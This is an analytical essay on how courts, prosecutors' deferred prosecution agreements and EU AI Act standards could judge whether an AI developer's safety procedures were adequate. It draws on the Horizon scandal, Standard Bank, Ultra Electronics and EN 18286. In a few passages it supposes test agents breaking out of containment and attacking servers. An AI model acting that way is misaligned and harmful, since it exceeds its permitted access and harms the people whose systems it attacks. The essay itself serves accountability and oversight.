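It would also have to manage the records it collected. *What Is To Come From The SFO In 2026?* (2026), by the business crime law firm BCL, reports that the Serious Fraud Office's failures to disclose evidence had recently caused one trial to collapse and led to a review of older cases. An investigation of an AI developer could involve more records than any bribery case, since agents can produce enormous logs of their own activity.

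### The presumption that computers work

The law made Misra's position worse. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed it in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought the requirement had become impractical. Courts then fell back on an older presumption that a machine was working correctly, which the prosecution has to prove only if the defendant can produce evidence that it was not. This is reasonable for a machine that anyone can check, such as a kitchen clock, but the evidence against Horizon was in Fujitsu's files.

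The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforming the presumption in January 2025. Its *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026), which set out changes to a criminal courts bill in October 2026, did not mention the presumption, which apparently still applies. American rule-makers have considered the opposite approach. In August 2025 they published for comment a draft federal Rule 707, which would require a party offering machine-generated evidence without an expert to show that the evidence meets the same reliability tests as expert testimony.

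In an AI case, the English presumption would often help the defendant. A developer might rely on a monitoring system that recorded no suspicious behaviour by its agents. The court would presume that the system had worked, and the developer would have to prove this only if the prosecution had some evidence of a fault. But only the developer could properly inspect the system. If Parliament creates an AI offence, it should at least stop a company from using the presumption to prove that its own safeguards worked.

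It is also unclear what "working correctly" would mean for the AI model. An accountant can say what total a broken accounting program should have given, but a model that attacks a server may be running exactly as its software requires, with no bug. It would be more useful for a court to ask whether the developer should have expected such behaviour and contained it, and neither keeping the presumption nor repealing it would answer that.

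### How courts test experts

A court that lacks technical knowledge gets it from experts, and England and the United States have rules meant to keep out unreliable ones. In English criminal trials, Part 19 of the Criminal Procedure Rules requires experts to give "objective and unbiased" opinions within their expertise. This duty overrides any obligation to the side that pays them. Their reports must state their qualifications, the facts and literature they relied on, and the range of opinion where experts disagree. They must also reveal anything that might undermine their reliability or impartiality. The court can order the experts to meet before trial and list their points of disagreement.

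The rules give less guidance on how a judge should decide whether an opinion is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The Law Commission proposed a statutory test in 2011. The government did not legislate, but the courts' practice directions later adopted many of the proposed factors, such as the quality of the data, the soundness of the method and whether other specialists have reviewed it.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is more explicit. The side calling an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony

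- will help the judge or jury with its specialised knowledge;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- applies those methods reliably to the case.

In *Daubert v Merrell Dow* (1993) the Supreme Court added questions a judge may ask about a method, including whether anyone has tested it, how often it goes wrong and whether specialists generally accept it. The burden of proof in Rule 702 became explicit only in December 2023, after some courts had admitted weak expert testimony and left juries to assess it.

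These tests are hard to apply to AI safety. Suppose an expert testifies that a careful developer would have spent six weeks attacking a model before release, instead of two days. She may well be right, but she could not give a known error rate for either approach, because nobody can count the dangerous abilities that testers missed. A judge could still admit her opinion based on her experience, as *Kumho Tire v Carmichael* (1999) allows for technical experts. But most people who have tested frontier models did so for a developer or with a developer's permission.

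Strict rules can also exclude an expert who is right. McLachlan was right that Horizon could produce false shortfalls, but he lacked the data to demonstrate it, and a judge applying Rule 702 rigorously might have kept his evidence from the jury. The same judge would probably have admitted Jenkins's evidence, because he had years of direct experience with the system. Any reliability test that is easier to pass with access to data favours the company's own witnesses, unless the court first gives the other side the same access.

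### Who could testify about frontier AI

Independent witnesses are scarce partly because so many AI specialists work in industry. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70% of people finishing AI doctorates in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Many of those who stayed in universities have received grants or computing resources from companies.

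An expert does not have to be independent to testify in England. In *R v Stubbs* (2006), the Court of Appeal accepted expert evidence from a bank's employee about the bank's own computer system and left the jury to weigh his employment. A developer's engineers could give evidence in the same way, and they often know most about what happened. The public inquiry into Horizon shows how dangerous this can be when nobody else in the courtroom can contradict them.

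Former employees know how the work is done, but may still own shares in the developer or have signed confidentiality agreements. Companies that test models for developers depend on those developers for access and often for fees. Staff of rival developers have a conflict of interest, since they might welcome a competitor's conviction but would not want a strict standard that could later apply to them. Government testers have fewer commercial ties, but would be awkward witnesses if their own institute had examined the model before release and raised no objection.

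The best available expert might be an academic with no current industry funding, working with a government tester who had no part in the original assessment. A court could probably find such a pair for one trial, but not for many, and they would need the developer's internal records to give useful evidence.

Civil courts have only begun to consider how careful AI developers are. The closest ruling is *Walters v OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in the company's position would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert testified that it led the industry in reducing such errors. The court also refused to treat releasing a system that sometimes makes mistakes as negligent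 in itself.

Walters v. OpenAI was a defamation claim with no jury trial, and Walters had to prove the company's fault. Under a criminal procedures defence, the company would instead have to prove that its procedures were adequate. But the case is still relevant because only one side had an expert, which left the court with little to measure OpenAI against except other companies. Doing better than other companies is weak evidence of care if the whole industry is careless. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most claims to proceed in another civil case, brought against the chatbot company Character Technologies over the suicide of a 14-year-old. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided whether the company's safeguards were good enough.

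### Repairing the courts' weaknesses

Judges could appoint their own experts. Rule 706 already allows this in American federal courts, although judges seldom use it. In the litigation over silicone breast implants, a judge appointed a panel of four scientists in 1996 to assess whether the implants caused disease. The panel, which was independent of both sides, reported in 1998 that the evidence did not show a link. A similar panel could tell a jury how other developers contain dangerous tests and whether the defendant's method was sound. But jurors may defer to the court's expert more than to anyone else, so a bad appointment could decide the case.

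An assessor is a specialist who sits with the judge and advises on technical matters. English courts have long used experienced mariners as assessors in shipping cases. An assessor could help a judge see that a developer's expert had avoided a question. The parties cannot cross-examine the assessor, so the judge should tell them what the assessor advised and let them respond. Assessors do not sit with criminal juries, and Parliament would probably have to create the role for an AI trial.

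Parliament could also replace the jury in some long or technical fraud and financial cases, which the Courts and Tribunals Bill would allow a judge to try alone. The Ministry of Justice kept this part of the bill in October 2026 when it dropped wider plans for trials without juries. In mid-November, *Will removing juries speed up fraud trials?* (Belton, 2026) still described the change as a proposal.

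MPs had debated it in committee in April, as recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 4* (2026). Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, gave the example of a fraud run through dozens of linked companies, with thousands of pages of bank records and expert accounting evidence. Yasmin Qureshi, a Labour MP and former prosecutor, replied that she had never seen a jury unable to follow a case. She argued that prosecutors must explain the evidence to a judge in the same way, so lawyers are to blame for any confusion. Her experience deserves some weight, but a juror who looks attentive may still misunderstand a statistical argument like Worden's. The House of Commons Justice Committee criticised the government for failing to provide firmer evidence that trials without juries save time.

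Under the bill, a judge sitting alone must deliver a reasoned judgment, as the legal commentator Rozenberg noted. This requirement is the most valuable part of the reform for setting a benchmark. A judge trying Skansen alone would have had to explain whether the missing policy, the lack of training or something else defeated the defence. Other Crown Court judges would not have to follow that explanation, but companies could read it and an appeal court could correct it.

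However, the bill may not cover the right offences. A shadow minister told the committee that the bill's list included bribery, but it is unclear whether that covers failing to prevent bribery. An AI offence would have to be added. The Criminal Bar Association (2026) pointed out in June that the bill would let the Secretary of State add offences by order. A minister could therefore remove juries from AI cases without a new Act, which would be convenient but would make the process somewhat less legitimate.

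A smaller reform would keep the jury and ask it to answer written questions. English judges already give juries written steps to follow towards a verdict, and an AI trial could require the jury to record its answers to some of them:

1. Did the developer identify the risk that led to the harm?
2. Did it test for that risk by methods that were reasonable at the time?
3. Was the system on which it ran the tests secure enough?

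If a jury convicted after answering "yes" to the first two questions and "no" to the third, every other developer would know to improve containment. The answers would be less informative than a judgment like Fraser's, and jurors might disagree over them even when they agreed on the verdict. This still seems the best compromise for a criminal court, because twelve citizens make the decision and companies learn more than they would from a verdict alone.

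### The case for leaving it to a court

Courts have advantages over ministries and standards committees that technical expertise cannot replace. A developer can spend years cultivating the officials who write guidance, but it cannot lobby jurors before a trial. Judges do not depend on the industry for future jobs, as a regulator's technical staff might. Witnesses must answer questions under oath, and lawyers can compel documents that a company would never send to a public consultation. The Post Office defended Horizon to journalists and MPs for years, and the most damaging evidence came out after a judge ordered disclosure.

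A jury also has to consider only the accident that happened, while people who write a benchmark in advance must imagine every kind. The jury can take into account any warnings that the developer's staff sent and their managers ignored.

Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked volunteers whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those deciding before any flood, 24% thought the precaution worthwhile. Of those judging the city after a flood, 57% thought it had been wrong to go without, and an instruction to ignore hindsight made little difference. A jury that has just heard about an attack on a hospital would find it at least as hard to see the decision as it looked beforehand. A benchmark written before the harm would give jurors a reference point, even if they could depart from it.

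Courts are therefore much better at judging one company's conduct than at telling other companies what to do. Courts also depend on someone bringing a case and on the company choosing to fight it. Large companies accused of failing to prevent bribery have usually pleaded guilty or made a deal with the prosecutor instead of asking a jury to assess their procedures. The Crown Court also had a record backlog of nearly 81,000 cases in autumn 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice.

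## Prosecutors and deferred prosecution agreements

A large company can avoid a jury trial by signing a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), under which the prosecutor charges the company but suspends the case while it meets agreed conditions. The two sides write down what the company failed to prevent, why its procedures fell short and how it will improve them. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) and the judges who approve its agreements have therefore published far more about adequate procedures than any jury has.

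### How an agreement is made

Parliament adapted the idea from the United States, and prosecutors have been able to use it since February 2014. Only an organisation can make a DPA, and only for an offence listed in Schedule 17 to the *Crime and Courts Act 2013*, which covers economic and financial crime. Leveson (2015), in *SFO v Standard Bank plc*, explained the procedure when he approved the first one:

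1. The prosecutor invites the company to negotiate. The prosecutor needs either enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, or a reasonable suspicion and good grounds to expect that evidence soon. A DPA must also serve the public interest better than a trial.
2. The two sides negotiate terms and agree a statement of facts, which may include admissions.
3. A judge examines the draft in private and decides whether a DPA is likely to be in the interests of justice, and whether its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. If the judge refuses, the parties can try again.
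4. When the terms are final, the judge decides whether the agreement actually is in the interests of justice, and whether the terms are still fair. A judge who approves it must give reasons in open court, and the prosecutor must publish the agreement and the reasons.
5. The prosecutor files the charge, which the Act immediately suspends. The company pays a penalty and carries out the other terms, which often include changes to its compliance programme (the policies, checks and training it uses to prevent crime).
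6. The agreement expires, after three years in Standard Bank's case, and the prosecutor drops the charge.

If the company breaks the terms, the prosecutor can ask the court to revive the case. Standard Bank promised not to dispute the statement of facts if that happened, which would have left it almost no chance of proving that its procedures were adequate. A company also cannot wait out the agreement by delaying payment. Simmons & Simmons' *SFO can enforce Deferred Prosecution Agreement after expiry date* reports that the High Court upheld a ruling that one agreement stayed in force past its stated end date because the company still owed money.

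### Why companies settle

The latest agreement shows what a company gains. In May 2026 Ultra Electronics, a British defence supplier, settled three charges of failing to prevent bribery in Oman and Algeria. Hilliard (2026), in *The Director of the Serious Fraud Office v Ultra Electronics Holdings Ltd*, approved a penalty based on the £6.79 million profit that the contracts should have brought. The SFO multiplied this by three because the offending was serious, took off 45% for the company's admissions and cooperation, and took off another 10% because the offences overlapped:

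£6.79 million × 3 × 0.55 × 0.9 = £10.08 million.

The same calculation gives £12.2 million with the usual one-third discount for a guilty plea, and £18.3 million with no discount, as after a conviction at trial.

Unlike Skansen, Ultra had government business to protect, so avoiding a conviction was probably worth more to it than the discount. Ultra told the SFO that a conviction might stop it from bidding for public contracts, and some of its work for governments is top secret. The SFO replied that failing to prevent bribery does not lead to automatic exclusion in the UK, although officials may still exclude a company for it.

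Prosecutors have their own reasons to settle. The SFO's case against London Mining took almost a decade to investigate and collapsed over the agency's disclosure failures. Old software had missed nearly 600,000 items of evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Can the SFO restore its credibility?* (2026) asked whether DPAs were becoming the SFO's most reliable way to hold large companies to account.

The SFO made 12 agreements between 2014 and July 2021, worth £1.7 billion, according to Mondaq's *SFO Announces Deferred Prosecution Agreement With Ultra Electronics*. It then made none for almost five years, possibly because companies preferred to keep quiet and see whether the SFO would find out. In April 2025 the office told companies they could expect an invitation to negotiate if they reported themselves promptly and cooperated. Law360's *SFO Opens Direct Line To Speed Corporate Self-Reporting* reports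 that the SFO has since given boards a direct line to its head of legal services to speed up settlement talks.

A frontier developer with government customers would have much the same reasons to settle as Ultra did. If Parliament made DPAs available for an AI offence, developers would probably learn about reasonable precautions mostly from these agreements.

### Standard Bank's missing check

In 2012 Tanzania's government wanted to borrow from international investors. Standard Bank, in London, and its Tanzanian sister company Stanbic offered to arrange this for 1.4% of the money raised. The deal stalled until Stanbic increased the fee to 2.4%, and the extra 1% was to go to a local firm called EGMA, whose chairman ran Tanzania's tax authority. The banks won the work and raised $600 million. Stanbic paid EGMA $6 million in March 2013, and most of it left the account in cash within ten days.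 Stanbic's staff raised the alarm, and in April Standard Bank reported the matter to the authorities before starting its own investigation.

Standard Bank did have procedures, which the Serious Fraud Office's *Statement of Facts* (2015) describes in detail. Under a policy introduced in February 2012, staff had to check every introducer and consultant, and show what work each had done for its fee. The bank's standard contract required introducers and consultants to promise that no government official was a director of their company or owned more than 10% of it. EGMA could not honestly have made that promise, because its chairman, a government official, owned a third of the company.

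But the policy did not clearly cover a firm that a sister company hired and paid. The London team thought the policy did not apply to EGMA, and the SFO accepted this reading as reasonable. The team asked nothing about EGMA's owners because it expected Stanbic to report any problem. Stanbic had done only the checks needed to open a bank account.

Training did not fill the gap. Much of it was online quizzes, which a former senior banker remembered as "a fun challenge to see how quickly you could pass them". The head of the London team attended a session on bribery through third parties two months before the payment, but the SFO found no record that he asked about EGMA afterwards.

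The SFO concluded that the bank had no realistic prospect of proving the procedures defence, because its policy was unclear and its training and communication had not made up for this. Leveson set out this reasoning and added that the arrangement "could and should have been prevented". His account is much more useful to other companies than the Skansen verdict, because it shows that a bank's checks must cover agents its partners hire.

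To remedy this gap, the Serious Fraud Office's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* required the bank to pay the accountancy firm PwC to review its anti-bribery policies, including those on intermediaries in joint deals whom the bank did not hire or pay itself. The bank then had to carry out PwC's recommendations to PwC's satisfaction. The prosecutor identified the failure but left PwC to decide what adequate procedures would look like. If someone paid another bribe, these improvements would not give the bank an automatic defence, and it could only offer them to a court as evidence.

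### Rolls-Royce and Ultra

Rolls-Royce's agreement in January 2017 was far larger, at about £497 million, and covered charges that included conspiracy to corrupt and failure to prevent bribery. The company had not reported itself at the outset, but Leveson approved the deal partly because of its exceptional cooperation. He also gave weight to protecting innocent employees and the defence industry, a consideration Hilliard cited nine years later when he approved Ultra's agreement. The compliance terms built on reviews by Lord Gold, whom Rolls-Royce had appointed in 2013 and who later sat on the Lords committee that reviewed the Bribery Act.

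Ultra reported suspected bribery in Algeria in 2018, and the SFO invited it to negotiate in 2021. The SFO withdrew from the talks the following year, after the company was late to disclose its conduct in Oman. By then Advent, a private equity firm, had bought Ultra, and Advent replaced the management. Talks resumed, and Hilliard gave particular weight to the company being effectively a different organisation from the one that committed the offences.

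Hilliard's judgment gives less detail than Leveson's about what had been wrong. Ultra's compliance programme failed, and the company accepted that it was inadequate, but Hilliard did not explain which controls were missing. He described the later reforms much more fully. Ultra appointed a chief compliance officer who reports to the board, made training compulsory, greatly reduced its use of intermediaries and hired a law firm to assess its risks. Competitors can learn from this what satisfied the SFO in 2026, but they cannot tell how much of it would have been enough in 2012.

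The SFO nonetheless argued that the agreement would help make Ultra "a model of good practice within the defence industry", against which others could assess its competitors. This comes close to claiming a role in setting the industry's benchmark. But Ultra's yearly reports on its programme go to the SFO, and the Act does not require anyone to publish them, so competitors may never see the practices they would be assessed against.

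### What prosecutors look for

The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO Guidance on Evaluating a Corporate Compliance Programme*, published on 26 November 2025, lists six decisions for which the office may need to judge a company's programme.

| Decision | What the SFO considers |
|---|---|
| Whether to prosecute | How effective the programme was at the time of the offence, and how effective it is at the time of charge |
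| Whether to agree a DPA | The programme at the time of the offence, when the company reported it and when the two sides make the agreement |
| Which compliance terms to include, and whether to appoint a monitor (an outsider who checks the reforms) | What changes the programme needs, and whether they are fair and proportionate |
| Whether the company has a defence to failing to prevent bribery | Whether its procedures were adequate at the time of the bribe |
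| Whether the company has a defence to failing to prevent fraud | Whether its procedures were reasonable at the time of the fraud, or whether it was reasonable to have none |
| What sentence is appropriate | How well the systems worked, how hard the company tried and what it saved by not doing more |

Improvements made after the offence cannot establish the defence, but they can persuade the SFO to offer a DPA or not to prosecute. A company therefore has a good reason to fix its systems quickly, even though a prosecutor might later treat the improvements as an admission, as happened to Skansen.

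The SFO insists that a programme must be more than a "paper exercise". It may interview staff, demand documents and question the company to find out what people actually did. It also looks for controls that someone checks, such as an approval process that is regularly audited. A developer that barred its test agents from the internet would therefore need evidence that someone had tested the barrier. A single failure does not prove that the procedures were inadequate, which matters for AI because a persistent agent may get past even a good barrier once.

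However, the office says it has no power to define adequacy. It says there is no formal interpretation beyond the ministers' guidance, and that no fixed set of answers will get a company a favourable decision. It repeats the ministers' six principles and suggests that foreign guidance may help.

One such source is the US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, which prosecutors use to assess whether a programme is well designed, applied in good faith with enough resources, and effective in practice. Since September 2024 they have also asked how a company manages the risks of the AI it uses, including whether it monitors the system and how quickly it can correct a bad decision. These questions suit a bank that uses AI to approve payments, but they would only be a starting point for a frontier developer, because they do not specify how secure a test environment should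 be or which result should stop a release. American law has no general procedures defence, so a good programme mainly helps a company by making prosecutors more lenient.

### Bargained facts and judicial approval

Lawyers treat these agreements as guidance on the defence. Osborne Clarke's *The dawn of the DPA* listed further guidance on adequate procedures as its first practical point from the Standard Bank case. Mondaq's *Ultra Electronics DPA* treated the Ultra case as a reminder to fit procedures to a company's specific risks. A compliance officer who wants to avoid a charge will study whatever the SFO has criticised, so prosecutors define adequacy in practice, despite the disclaimers in their guidance.

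But nobody tests their opinion in court. Standard Bank could have argued that it had a strict policy on consultants, trained its staff and had no reason to distrust its sister company. The SFO had already accepted that the team's reading of the policy was reasonable. A jury might well have rejected this argument, but the bank gave up the chance to make it. It also promised not to contradict the agreed facts in public. A company with a fair chance of winning may still concede that its procedures were inadequate, because a settlement is cheaper.

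The company also has a large part in writing the account. Standard Bank's statement of facts relied heavily on evidence that the bank's lawyers had gathered and the bank had volunteered. The SFO's guidance assumes that a company eligible for a DPA will probably already have an effective compliance programme. If so, the DPA's compliance terms may largely confirm reforms that the company's own advisers designed, as Ultra's did.

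In his final judgment on Standard Bank, Leveson responded to the criticism that a deferred prosecution agreement is a private compromise. He pointed out that a judge examines each agreement independently and that the public can scrutinise it once it is published. He regarded the court's detailed scrutiny as a critical difference from the American system. This scrutiny protects against secret or overly lenient deals, since a judge who is not satisfied can refuse to approve them.

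The judge's approval is a much weaker check on the benchmark, because the judge has to decide whether a settlement is just and its terms are fair, but not what adequate procedures would have been. Hilliard made no findings of fact and worked from what the two sides had agreed. No expert witness told him that Ultra's new programme was excessive or still had gaps.

Published agreements also show other companies which procedures failed, but not which ones were adequate. When prosecutors conclude that a company's procedures were adequate, they have good reason to drop the case and need not explain why. The SFO could reduce this problem by publishing anonymised summaries of cases in which it accepted the defence.

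When the first agreement appeared, Allen & Overy's *First UK deferred prosecution agreement between the SFO and a bank* noted that leading anti-corruption groups feared settlements were weakening deterrence. The Rolls-Royce and Ultra cases give some support to a related concern, that a company important to national defence has an extra argument against conviction. A frontier developer whose models a government relied on could make the same argument, which would not be available to a start-up.

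### Terms for an AI developer

Parliament would first have to add the AI offence to Schedule 17, because harm done by an AI system is not in itself an economic or financial crime. Prosecutors would also need different skills. To assess Ultra's programme, the SFO examined policies, training records, expense claims and line management. For an AI developer, it would need to examine test results, staff warnings, logs of what the agents did and the settings of the computers they ran on. The SFO's guidance already allows prosecutors to bring in outside help. They would need it before negotiations began, because otherwise only the developer's engineers would understand the evidence.

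After a harmful break-in by agents during a test, the compliance terms might be:

- The developer appoints a reviewer whom the prosecutor approves, who does no other paid work for it and who has full access to its models, records and staff.
- The reviewer examines how the developer contains its agents during training, testing and internal use, whether they run on its own computers or a contractor's.
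- The reviewer tries to defeat the containment, instead of only reading the policy on it.
- The developer does not repeat the kind of test that caused the harm until the reviewer confirms that it has fixed the weaknesses.
- The reviewer repeats the work before each major new model and publishes a summary that leaves out details useful to attackers.

The clause on contractors applies the lesson of Standard Bank, whose staff relied on another company's checks without finding out what they were. The last clause would let other developers learn from the review, something neither Standard Bank's terms nor Ultra's required.

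The timetable would have to be much shorter than Standard Bank's. The bank had three months to agree the scope of the review, PwC had six more to report, and the bank then had a year to carry out the recommendations. A frontier developer could release several models in those 21 months. The parties can change the terms with the court's approval, but it would be quicker to write only the required result into the agreement and let the reviewer update the methods. The reviewer would then set much of the benchmark, so the choice of reviewer would matter more than the wording of the agreement.

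The prosecutor would also need a way to calculate the penalty, which must be broadly comparable to the fine after a guilty plea. The bribery guideline starts from the profit on the contract, but an agent that breaks into a server during a test earns nothing. The guideline also includes a measure based on the costs a company avoided. Suppose a developer saved £2 million by not isolating its test computers properly. Tripling that amount and applying a 50% discount for cooperation gives £3 million, which a frontier developer would hardly notice. The Sentencing Council for England and Wales would need to write a guideline for the AI offence based on the harm done or risked.

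## EN 18286, the first EU harmonised standard for the AI Act

Under EU product law, companies can find out in advance which procedures will pass by reading technical standards that private bodies write and the European Commission approves. British ministers and prosecutors have refused to give companies this information, and juries cannot give it in advance. A company that follows an approved EU standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must accept that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it does not. In October 2026 EN 18286, on quality management, became the first standard to have this effect under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

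### From the law to the presumption

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For example, the Act requires these systems to be appropriately accurate but gives no figure for accuracy.

The table traces EN 18286 from the AI Act to the presumption of conformity. The date of the first request comes from the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, and the dates of approval and citation come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

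| Step | Who acts | What happened with EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Essential requirements | The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments | Article 17 of the 2024 Act required providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system |
| Request | The Commission | It asked for AI standards on 22 May 2023 and revised the request in June 2025 |
| Drafting | JTC 21, a committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | It completed a draft for public comment in October 2025 |
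| Approval | CEN and CENELEC | They adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 |
| Assessment | The Commission | It compared the standard with the Act |
| Citation in the EU's Official Journal | The Commission | Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 took effect on 14 October 2026 |

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They set up JTC 21 in June 2021, and experts join it through those national bodies. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement in a standard and "should" only a recommendation. An annex matches the standard's clauses to articles of the law, and the presumption of conformity covers only the articles listed there.

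Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings but do not draft the standards. They assess the finished text with a checklist, which the Commission described in its reply to the Ombudsman in February 2026. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, other people should be able to repeat its tests, and its requirements should apply to the product, not to the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 does not fit the last criterion well, because a quality management system belongs to a company, and the draft of October 2025 had a clause on competence and another on resources. The Commission cited the standard anyway, so it presumably applied that criterion loosely.

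According to the European Commission's published FAQ, once a standard is cited, the authorities have to disprove the conformity of a company that follows it. The company must still obey the law, but it can point to a shared method instead of defending its own in detail. It can also ignore the standard and prove compliance another way. If a national government or the European Parliament thinks a cited standard is too weak, it can formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

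### What the standard covers

A provider that implements EN 18286 is presumed to comply with Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Article 17(1) requires written policies and procedures on 13 subjects, including testing, data management, the reporting of serious incidents and the responsibilities of managers. The standard also appears to cover the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires a provider to write its technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date.

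The October 2025 draft, published as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines quality as compliance with everything the Act requires of providers. It has clauses on checking a system during development, controlling later changes, monitoring it in use and correcting failures. An annex describes how to consult people whose rights a system might affect, but it is only informative, so a company can follow the standard without using it.

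A company that follows such a text will have a testing procedure, but it may be a poor one. Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards cannot set meaningful pass marks for every sector, because a miss rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would set them in separate "profiles" for each use.

Quality management is one of ten subjects on which the Commission requested standards. The others include risk management, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity, and apparently none of them has a cited standard yet. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), the cybersecurity standard, was still a draft in July 2026. Even a provider with an exemplary quality management system therefore has no presumption that its product is secure.

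General-purpose models, the main products of frontier developers, have no harmonised standard either. Article 40 of the Act would allow one, but the Commission says in its answers that the standards now in preparation focus on high-risk systems. Frontier developers have a voluntary code of practice instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms in its preamble that such codes give no presumption of conformity.

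The legal basis for EN 18286's presumption is somewhat uncertain. For high-risk systems, Article 40 attaches the presumption to Section 2 of Chapter III of the Act, which the European Commission's revised request described as covering Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is in Section 3. The Omnibus refers to a presumption for both sections, which suggests that legislators believed Article 17 was included. Regulators may never be concerned about this, but a defendant in a criminal trial would want the statute to settle it.

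### Late standards and a postponed law

JTC 21 missed the first request's deadline of April 2025. Two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. JTC 21 could not simply adopt the existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, because the Commission had concluded that its concept of risk and overall aim differed too much from the Act's.

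AI is also hard to standardise. Standards normally rely on settled test methods that give independent laboratories the same result, but an AI model can answer the same question differently each time, and providers update their models often. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that laboratories should check whether measured properties, such as an error rate, stay stable under controlled changes, and report how much they vary. This is sensible, but a committee would still have to agree on how much variation is safe.

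CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures, adopted in October 2025 and intended to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote that normally follows, and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version. EN 18286 may have had a formal vote after all, since CEN's record of the draft shows one closing on 11 June 2026.

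Skipping the vote is a reasonable way to save time when nobody has found a serious fault. Leaving the comments for the next version is riskier. If somebody pointed out during the enquiry that a test was easy to cheat, companies could still rely on the uncorrected text until JTC 21 replaced it.

EN 18286 took almost 41 months from the first request to citation, of which only about three came between adoption and citation. Drafting, which requires most of the expertise, took the longest.

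The delay eventually led the EU to postpone the Act's high-risk duties. The Omnibus moved the start date for uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of duties would have applied. Its preamble attributes the postponement to the late standards and to national governments' slowness in setting up the authorities needed to enforce the Act.

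These postponements of 16 and 12 months are much longer than the three-month wait for the bribery guidance in 2011. There is no good evidence that companies slowed the drafting on purpose. But companies help write the standards, and any company that wants to delay a duty now knows that a late standard can do so.

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so at that stage, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. A British AI offence could rely on a similar power only if the government had a draft ready before the deadline passed.

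### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about JTC 21 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name the clients they represented.

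Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened inquiry 1974/2025/MIK in September 2025 and asked the Commission 13 questions. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho thought this was hard to reconcile with recent rulings of the EU's highest court, which treat harmonised standards as part of EU law.

In its reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the drafting and check the result. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act. The Commission had no official figures on who else took part and relied on a survey begun in March 2025, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

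The survey does not refute the complaint. The Commission gave no response rate or breakdown, and the full results are on a platform that requires a login. "Independents" might include consultants who work for technology companies. A headcount also doesn't show who wrote the text, and an engineer whose employer pays for her time can attend many more meetings than a volunteer. But the campaigners would struggle to prove their case too, because the committee's platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

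EN 18286 itself is not an obvious case of capture by the largest companies. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for the quality management standard. The consumer body ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But small firms also sell AI systems and have their own reasons to want light requirements. ANEC's EU funding averages about €1.37 million a year and has to pay for its work on all kinds of standards.

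Anjinho also asked about applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would shut out AI providers and deprive the committee of expertise it badly needed. That is a good reason not to exclude company experts, but publishing their employers' names would not exclude anyone. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model, which is a weak reason for secrecy about people who draft texts with legal effect.

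In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho welcomed the detailed reply but wrote that important questions about transparency remained. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness from the standards bodies. She has apparently not published a decision since.

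A committee on frontier models would have as much trouble finding independent experts as a criminal court would. The committee should at least publish who employs or pays each member and which members wrote each clause. A jury could then take into account whether the defendant's own staff had drafted the text the defendant relied on.

### A presumption in a criminal trial

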